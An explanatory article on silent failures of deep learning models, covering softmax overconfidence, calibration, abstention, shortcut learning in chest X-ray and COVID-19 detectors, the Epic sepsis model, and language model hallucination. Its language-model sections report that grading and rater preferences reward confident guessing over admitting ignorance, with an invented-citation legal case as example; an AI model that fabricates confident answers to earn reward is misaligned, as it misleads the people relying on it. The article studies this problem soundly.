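# Silent failure of deep learning models in medicine, law and driving, and the case for measuring interpretability

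## What is a silent failure, and what does the user lack when one happens?

A silent failure is a wrong output from a computer model that comes with no warning. The term comes mainly from research on deep learning, the technique behind software that reads X-rays, drafts legal text and detects pedestrians for automated cars. A radiologist, lawyer or driver who receives such an output sees much the same thing as if it were right, so they have no particular reason to check it. One proposed remedy is interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Some researchers also want to measure interpretability as a number, using a stated procedure that others can repeat.

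### Networks, confidence and explanations

A deep network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a chest X-ray. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. By 2016, some networks had more than 200 layers. Engineers run the network on many examples with known answers, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Because the weights are learned this way rather than chosen by hand, the finished network contains no written rule that a person could look up to find out why it gave a particular answer.

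A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed set. In a deep network, the last layer produces a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The network predicts the label with the largest share. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 4 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "no pneumonia". Pneumonia's share is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. With scores of 2 and 1, the network would still predict pneumonia, but the share would be 73%.

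That percentage is the simplest confidence score, a number attached to a prediction that is meant to be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong. It looks like a probability of being right, but the way it is calculated doesn't guarantee that it is one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) examined a network that reads handwritten digits and found that its wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, although its right answers tended to score higher.

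A confidence score indicates how far to rely on an output, while an explanation is anything shown to a person as the reason for that output. Many explanations are attributions, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that lays a coarse heat map over an image to mark the regions that raised the network's score for a chosen label. SHAP, which is common for tables of data such as patient records, gives each feature a positive or negative number for how far it moved the prediction from the model's average prediction. Both methods produce explanations for wrong outputs as readily as for right ones.

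### The four outcomes of a prediction

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term "silent failure" for an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score. This is one of four possible combinations, since a prediction can be right or wrong and its confidence can be high or low. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases.

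| | High confidence (accepted) | Low confidence (flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | Correct and accepted: 810 | False alarm: 90 |
| **Wrong prediction** | Silent failure: 40 | Caught failure: 60 |

The classifier in the example gets 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong. Its operators set a threshold and pass every case that scores below it to a person, a practice known as abstention. The person has to review 150 cases, of which the classifier got 60 wrong and 90 right. Of the 850 accepted cases, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% of all cases to 4.7% of accepted ones. But the remaining 40 errors are no easier to find than before, and may be harder, since they have now passed a check.

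A stricter threshold would catch some of the 40 but raise more false alarms. Because the count depends so heavily on the threshold operators choose, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose averaging the error rate among accepted cases over all possible thresholds. Their measure also rewards a classifier for making fewer errors, which is sensible because fewer errors leave fewer chances for a silent failure.

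Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on how confidence is scored. Bungert and colleagues show a misclassified medical image from a clinical centre that supplied none of the training data. The ordinary softmax score gave the prediction low confidence, but a different scoring method gave it high confidence, so the mistake was caught under the first score and silent under the second. A low score is also useless if nothing acts on it. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a simulated car whose pedestrian detector dropped from a confidence of 0.95 to 0.6 for three video frames while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian. They count this as a silent failure because the rest of the system did not respond to the drop, which is a looser use of the term than the one in the table.

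Calibration does not solve the problem either. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right over many cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns 95% confidence to its prediction for each of 200 patients. On average, ten of those predictions will be wrong, and the doctor cannot tell from the score which ones.

When a system shows its users no confidence score, the right-hand column of the table is empty, and every error is silent unless the reader spots it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, widens the term to cover such cases. Under her definition, a failure is silent when none of the measurements in use can distinguish it from normal working. Her examples include the New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief with six non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. This definition fits law better than the four-cell table does, but it makes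 silent failures harder to count, because whether an error qualifies depends on which checks are in place.

Reliability engineers use a similar term, "fail-silent", for the opposite behaviour. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a fail-silent node as a self-checking computer that either works correctly or stops once it detects an internal failure. When the node goes silent, the machines around it can detect the failure and respond. A classifier that fails silently, by contrast, keeps producing labels at the usual rate, with no crash or error code. The closest thing to fail-silent design in deep learning is abstention, where the system withholds a prediction it cannot support.

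### Warning, reason and correction

The people harmed by a silent failure are mostly end-users, who act on a model's output or are subject to it. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) describes them as people who may not understand how the network works but are most affected by its outputs. When an output is wrong, an end-user may lack a warning that it is wrong, a reason why it is wrong, or a means of correcting it. Writers often fail to distinguish between these, which causes much of the confusion about what explanations can do.

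Face recognition shows that a user can know the right answer without knowing why a system failed, and vice versa. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, built "specification sheets" for image classifiers, which are short lists in plain words of the conditions under which a system tends to fail. Their example is a face recogniser that is likely to fail if the image is blurry or the face is not turned to the camera. If such a system names the person in a blurry photograph, the user can learn from the sheet that the name may be wrong, and roughly why, but not who the person is. The face data in their experiments covered 60 celebrities, so ruling out one name would still leave 59. A user who recognises the person can correct the label, but without a sheet she doesn't learn why the system went wrong or whether it will get the next photograph wrong too.

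In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) also point out that a warning of failure may not reveal the right answer. They trained a separate model to predict, from the input image alone, whether a vision system would fail on it. When a system has a very large range of possible outputs, as in labeling every pixel of a street scene, knowing that its output is wrong gives little information about the right one. Knowing that a yes-or-no answer is wrong would reveal the right one, but a warning rarely proves that the answer is wrong. Their example is a classifier that must decide whether an object is red from a black-and-white photograph. The warning means that the classifier's answer shouldn't be trusted, but it gives no reason to trust the opposite answer either.

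Correcting an error also depends on having enough time and a procedure for changing the decision. A doctor can read the X-ray again, but a driver may have a second or less to react. A defendant may know why a risk score is wrong and still have no procedure for getting it changed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that proposed European rules called for automated decisions to be contestable, but that hardly any published work on interpretability addressed this. He suggested that an explanation would help people contest a decision only if it made claims that someone could show to be false and if the decision could then change.

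### The argument for measured interpretability

Researchers were complaining that vision systems fail without warning before the current wave of deep learning products. Zhang and colleagues wrote that such systems "fail abruptly without warning or explanation", and two years later Selvaraju and colleagues opened their Grad-CAM paper with nearly the same words. They added that the user is left "staring at an incoherent output, wondering why", and called for transparent models that explain their predictions. Devi Parikh, a computer vision researcher, is an author of both papers and of the work on specification sheets.

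In a silent failure, the output looks coherent and the user doesn't suspect a problem. A user who sees an incoherent output, by contrast, has already noticed the failure and lacks only the reason for it. A heat map meant to explain the output will help this user if it is accurate, but a user who suspects nothing has not asked for an explanation. The claim that explanations also work as warnings needs separate evidence.

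Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that a system's designers could not write down everything they wanted from it. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which statistics can quantify. One of their examples is a clinical system built to control cholesterol that does not consider whether patients will keep to the treatment. Such a system could be accurate and well calibrated on the question its designers posed, but its confidence scores would not reveal the omission because they concern only that question. An explanation might reveal it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. They add that nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task, so developers may be unable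 to flag all undesirable outputs in advance.

Joined together, the complaint and the remedy make an argument in four steps:

1. Deep networks sometimes give wrong outputs with no warning.
2. End-users therefore cannot correct those outputs, because they have no reason to doubt them and no clue to what went wrong.
3. Explanations of how a network reached its output would supply the missing clues.
4. Explanations can themselves mislead, so somebody must measure their quality before end-users rely on them.

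The least controversial part of the argument is that networks fail without warning, although how often they do so varies widely with the task and the confidence score. The claim that end-users cannot correct such failures is too strong, because a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing anything about the model that produced it, provided that something prompts her to check. The claim holds best where the user has no other way to find the answer, or no time to look for it.

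Most of the dispute concerns whether explanations supply the missing clues. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) restates the hopeful view that interpretability is valuable because it can identify why models fail and point to possible fixes. It also concedes that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the owners of many powerful commercial models do not release. A hospital or law firm that rents such a model could not apply those methods even if they worked perfectly. Yang and Wang doubt that attributions such as SHAP give an operator much to act on, and prefer a separate monitor that checks the system's behaviour against written safety rules. Even Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from the need for explanation, such as postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, because errors have no serious consequences or because long study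 and use have already earned people's trust. A developer who could test a diagnostic model that thoroughly might reasonably claim the same exemption.

The call for measurement rests on Lipton's warning that a method tuned to satisfy the people who read its explanations may produce plausible but misleading ones. Researchers now distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could make a silent failure worse, since the user would have a wrong answer and a convincing reason to believe it. Interpretability is hard to measure, however. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the evaluations of their day relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) still found few metrics for a property that depends on what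 a human finds understandable. Lipton advised anyone who claims interpretability to fix a specific definition and show evidence that their method meets it. A high score for faithfulness, for example, would not establish that a doctor who sees the explanation catches more errors.

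## Why does a network give no sign that it is wrong, and can its confidence score supply one?

A classifier computes its confidence score from the same internal numbers as its prediction, so whatever misleads the prediction can also mislead the score. Looking up a citation or rereading an X-ray brings in new information, which a softmax confidence score cannot do. Confidence scores still have strong practical advantages, because they require almost no extra computation, nobody has to interpret them, and a program can act on them faster than a driver can react to a warning light. If they reliably fell whenever a model was wrong, end-users would need explanations much less, at least as warnings.

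### Softmax on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax always divides 100% among the labels in the training data, and usually none of those labels means "something else". A network that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will split 100% between the two even for a photograph of a cat. With two labels, the percentages depend only on the gap between the network's two scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first label 88%, and scores of 10 and 0 give it 99.995%. The scores are weighted sums, and they can be far apart even on an input unlike anything in the training data.

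In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common family of networks becomes nearly certain of a label for almost any input that is scaled up far enough. These networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From then on, apart from the constants, the gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to the factor. With two labels, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of about 10 at five times the distance,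 which raises the confidence from 88% to 99.995%, and further scaling brings it arbitrarily close to 100%.

Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides every score by the same constant to make the confidence less extreme, but a gap between scores that grows without limit will still do so after the division. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions at issue have high confidence.

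The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested the effect on images. They scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the result back into the valid brightness range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

Natural images gave less extreme results. A network that sorts photographs of animals and vehicles into ten classes averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its labels. The researchers then retrained the network to spread its confidence equally across all labels when shown noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On a related collection of photographs with a hundred other classes,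 however, the average stayed at 76%. The retraining worked on images that look nothing like the training data but not on similar ones, and a scan from another hospital or a street in another city looks much like the data a network was trained on.

Only some network designs are overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that in an older type of network, which scores an input by its closeness to the training examples, confidence approaches an equal split among all labels as inputs move far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class to a ReLU network is enough to stop its confidence from approaching 100% on such inputs. Neither result helps much with inputs close to the training data.

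### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Many errors involve inputs that look ordinary. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, even one that is not a sound reason for it, which researchers call a shortcut. Suppose that in a set of farm photographs every cow stands on grass and every horse in a stable. A network might learn to add 3 to its "cow" score for grass and subtract 3 for a stable, but add only 1 for a cow's shape and subtract only 1 for a horse's. If the "horse" score stays at 0, a cow on grass scores 4, and the network predicts "cow" with 98% confidence. A horse in a stable scores −4, and the network predicts "horse" with the same confidence.

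Then somebody photographs a horse on grass. The score is 3 − 1 = 2, so the network predicts "cow" with 88% confidence. The horse's shape lowered the score, but the grass outweighed it. An operator who accepts every prediction above 80% would accept this error. Testing the network on more photographs from the same farms would not have revealed the problem, because grass predicts cows there too. The network would have scored perfect accuracy, so its high confidence would have seemed justified.

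The horse on grass is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In hospitals, the look of a particular scanner's images can have the same role as the grass. Shift can also cause silent failures when the features are sound. Bungert and colleagues studied confident errors on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which they had kept out of the training data. Some of the malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and so resembled benign lesions. In another example, brightening the image was enough to give a malignant lesion the smooth, pale look of a benign one. In both cases the classifier relied on real properties of the skin, but those properties no longer corresponded to the same diagnosis.

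### Why language models guess

A language model applies softmax at every step of its output, with the words in its vocabulary as the labels. Each share estimates how likely a word is to come next in text of that kind. The shares therefore measure confidence in the wording, and a false sentence can consist entirely of predictable words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

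Kalai and colleagues trace such answers first to pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one that the text omits. The proof links writing statements to judging them. Any language model can be used to judge statements if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test confuses valid and invalid birthdays, the model must be giving substantial probability to invalid ones, and will sometimes write them. The paper shows that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging, minus two corrections. These corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, and when the model is calibrated in a weak sense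 that pretraining tends to produce.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Calibration is part of the cause, because a model that never erred on such facts would have to depart from the statistics of its training text.

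Kalai and colleagues deny that this makes errors inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would make none. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents their account alongside a more pessimistic one from Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any inconsistency between the model's output and the true answer, so "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

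Developers train the model further after pretraining, partly to make false statements rarer, but common grading methods reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy was slightly lower.

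Human raters add to the pressure on models to sound confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the automatic reward models trained on these ratings learn the same preference. A model can then earn more reward for a fluent invention than for admitting that it doesn't know. This is one way a lawyer can end up with an invented citation in faultless legal prose.

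### What calibration leaves out

Users cannot tell which predictions are wrong even from a perfectly calibrated score, like the one in the earlier example of 200 patients. In the extreme case, a classifier assigns 90% confidence to every one of 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold either accepts all the cases or rejects them all.

A badly calibrated score, however, can be quite good at finding errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence always equals its true chance of being right. The second rescales the same numbers to between 90% and 100% without changing their order, so a prediction with a 50% chance of being right gets 95%. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration,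 groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second.

Both models' scores separated right predictions from wrong ones equally well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one had the higher score about 82% of the time under either model. This figure is the area under the ROC curve, or ROC-AUC, and chance would give 50%. Squeezing the scores had changed their size but not their order, and only the order matters for finding errors.

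Language models seem to show the same split between the size of the scores and their order. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but much less closely after reinforcement learning. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured four families of small open models before and after developers trained them on preferences between answers. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, though, the models were about as well calibrated as before preference training, and their scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well.

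Calibration is still useful. A doctor who sees a single score needs it to match the model's actual chance of being right, and an operator who wants at most one error in ten accepted cases needs to know where to set the threshold.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A system that abstains when its confidence is low works well only if its wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Researchers test this with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Suppose five predictions, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table shows coverage and risk as an operator lowers the threshold and accepts them one at a time.

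| Cases accepted | Latest case | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The average of the five risks is 0.197. If both errors had ranked last, the risks would have been 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.4, and the average 0.13, which is the lowest possible with two errors in five cases. Random rankings would average 0.4, the classifier's error rate without abstention. The average of the risks approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, the measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommended.

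Bernhardt and colleagues object that AURC can make one confidence score look better than another when it isn't, because AURC also rewards the classifier's accuracy. For example, a more accurate classifier that makes one error in five cases, and gives that error the fourth-highest confidence, gets an average of 0.09. That beats the 0.13 of the perfect ranking above, even though the error should have ranked last. They prefer ROC-AUC for comparing scores. AURC suits a hospital choosing between complete systems, but a researcher testing a new confidence score has to hold the classifier fixed.

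Conformal prediction is a different approach to abstention. The system outputs a set of labels instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. An operator first runs the trained classifier on labelled cases that it did not train on, and records the share the classifier gave to the true label in each. With 999 cases and a chosen probability of 90%, the hundredth-lowest share becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the system lists every label whose share reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3, shares of 0.95 and 0.05 produce a single label. Shares of 0.55 and 0.45 produce both labels, and the system can pass that case to a person.

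The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, since a bad classifier produces larger sets. But it assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 999, so that it was equally likely to appear anywhere among them. Images from a new scanner break that assumption. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the rate may be much lower for patients with a rare disease and higher for everyone else. Nothing marks the 10% of cases in which the set misses the true label. A confident error on a familiar-looking image will usually still be a silent failure, producing a set that contains only a wrong label.

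### Tests on medical images

Bungert and colleagues ran the broadest of the medical comparisons. Its four tasks were to classify skin lesions, chest X-rays, microscope images of cells, and nodules in lung CT scans. For the first of three kinds of shift, they corrupted some images with blur, noise, distortion or changes of brightness. For the other two, they tested other classifiers on images from a clinic, dataset or laboratory batch absent from the training data, or on types of lesion or nodule absent from it. The table gives the AURC of the plain softmax score as a percentage. Lower is better, and a dash marks a combination that they did not include.

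| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New source | Unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |

The skin-lesion classifier has by far the best result without shift but one of the two worst with it. Its average risk rose from 0.544% to 49.3% when it was tested on two kinds of keratosis, one benign and one malignant, that were missing from its training data. Guessing "benign" or "malignant" at random, with random confidence scores, would give about 50%. AURC alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from a worse classifier and how much from a worse confidence score. But if the classifier got half of these lesions wrong, a score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have brought the average down to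 about 15%, so on that assumption the actual score was close to useless. A hospital that tested this system only on familiar lesion types would have seen excellent results and no sign of the problem.

The study compared nine scores. One was plain softmax, and another was the entropy of the softmax shares, which is high when the shares are spread evenly. Several were versions of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. Others came from networks trained to predict their own errors. ConfidNet, for example, adds a second network that estimates the share the classifier gave to the true label.

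Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives beats plain softmax across a realistic range of failures, although their results slightly favor dropout. They call averaging the softmax shares over dropout runs the best method overall. It matched or improved on plain softmax in 12 of the 13 combinations, but never by more than about one percentage point. Combining dropout with Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network with an option to hold back from a prediction, brought larger gains on familiar data. On lung nodules it cut the average risk from 6.69% to 3.97%, but it did worse than plain softmax when the researchers corrupted the lung images.

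Some scores' rankings changed even within a single kind of shift. One learned score was the best on skin images from the New York clinic but did poorly on those from a clinic in Barcelona. Dropout made error detection worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. An operator would have to know which shift was coming to pick the right score, and could then add suitable images to the training data instead.

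Bernhardt and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier without deliberately shifting the data. They tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently outperformed plain softmax. They repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs and found the same. Combining several networks into an ensemble raised accuracy but did not consistently improve the detection of the remaining errors. Softmax was useful, with a ROC-AUC above 0.75 on every dataset. But when they set the threshold so that 20% of correct predictions raised a false alarm, the share of errors that went undetected was still very high on most datasets.

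The earlier study by Jaeger and colleagues covered shifts but no biomedical tasks, and Bungert and colleagues describe its results as generally consistent with their own. The agreement between the studies is reassuring because they used different data, and Bernhardt and colleagues also used a different measure. But both medical studies used network designs from before 2020, so their exact figures may not apply to current systems.

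### Tests on language models

For language models, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. Each question would state a confidence target *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75. To answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target, a model would need a usable estimate of that chance.

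*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The researchers also tried a simple check in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. With GPT-5, the check lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on most leaderboards, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducted a point for each error. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. Yet with a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below the zero they would have got by answering "I don't know" to every question.

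A model that abstains more often is not necessarily following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions with a stated target of 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so most of the apparent caution came from the prompt's wording. The models barely responded to the target even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. A single researcher ran the trial, which included no frontier models. The four larger models in the earlier trial did respond to the penalty, though too weakly.

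Another option is to train a model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives a moderate reward for "I don't know". The training reduced wrong answers considerably without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states in the prompt how answering and abstaining will be scored, which suits a firm that rents a model it cannot retrain. Moon reads its results as showing that whether abstaining earns any reward matters more than how large the reward is.

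An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". He recalibrated this probability on questions with known answers and accepted only answers that scored above a target. At a target of 50%, the system answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those. At 75%, it answered 17% and was right on 82% of those, and at 90% it answered only 4%. The score carries information about errors, but a user who wants high reliability gets very few answers, at least from models of this size.

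The method was also vulnerable to distribution shift. When Moon recalibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, with a target of 75%, the result was worse than refusing every question. When the two sets were swapped, the threshold was too cautious, which did less harm. For one model, recalibrating on 100 labelled questions also gave a worse result than always abstaining, while using 200 gave a slightly better one. A firm that wanted such an alarm would therefore need a few hundred checked answers to the kinds of questions its staff ask, and a new set whenever those questions changed.

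## How do silent failures arise in medicine?

Shortcuts like the grass in the cow photographs also occur in medical images, and two studies of chest X-rays document them well.

### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new patients from both systems and on 3,807 images from a third system, in Indiana. The study involved no clinicians and simulated a screening tool that would have given its user a pneumonia score for each image.

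The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. The ROC-AUC was 0.931 for new patients from the two training systems combined, but 0.815 for patients from Indiana. It was also lower for Mount Sinai alone (0.805) and NIH alone (0.733) than for the two combined.

The reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH about 80% of the images without pneumonia. Suppose a model scores images only by hospital, and always scores Mount Sinai images higher. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and the model ranks them correctly. About 2% of the time the hospitals are reversed,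 and it ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 25% both images come from the same hospital, and the model does no better than chance. Overall, it ranks about 86% of pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignores the image itself, and it scored 0.861.

A network can easily learn this rule from the images. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from either hospital system used in training. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

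The researchers then varied how useful the shortcut was. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% in both systems, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the score a developer would see and apparently lowered the score in Indiana, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

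Keeping a model within one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the ward patients. A network distinguished the two sets of images without error. The researchers noticed the differences, including inverted colours in the stored emergency images, only when they looked through the images by hand. A doctor looking at the same images would have had no clue that the scanner could affect the score.

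Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. It did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop was the same for simpler models, and for the original model when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

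DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find out what the detectors relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, arrows, image corners or the diaphragm. The researchers confirmed the role of the side markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

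This is good evidence that attributions can reveal a shortcut, but the researchers who read them had access to the model and already suspected a fault because of the drop in Spain. The heat maps then helped them work out what was wrong. A doctor using such a detector at a new hospital would have lacked both clues.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at other hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts also work there. They found that networks could tell from new hospitals' X-rays what sex a patient was and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. If either was related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a COVID-19 detector could rely on it and still pass the test. They conclude that developers should have to explain a model before clinical use.

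Checking the data is another way to find shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. The method can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers on the COVID-19 study, as saying that better data had a sizable effect on performance and new network designs a limited one.

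### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that if the score has reached 6, a pop-up interrupts the doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart. When the model misses a case, there is no pop-up, and the chart looks just like that of a patient without sepsis.

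In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

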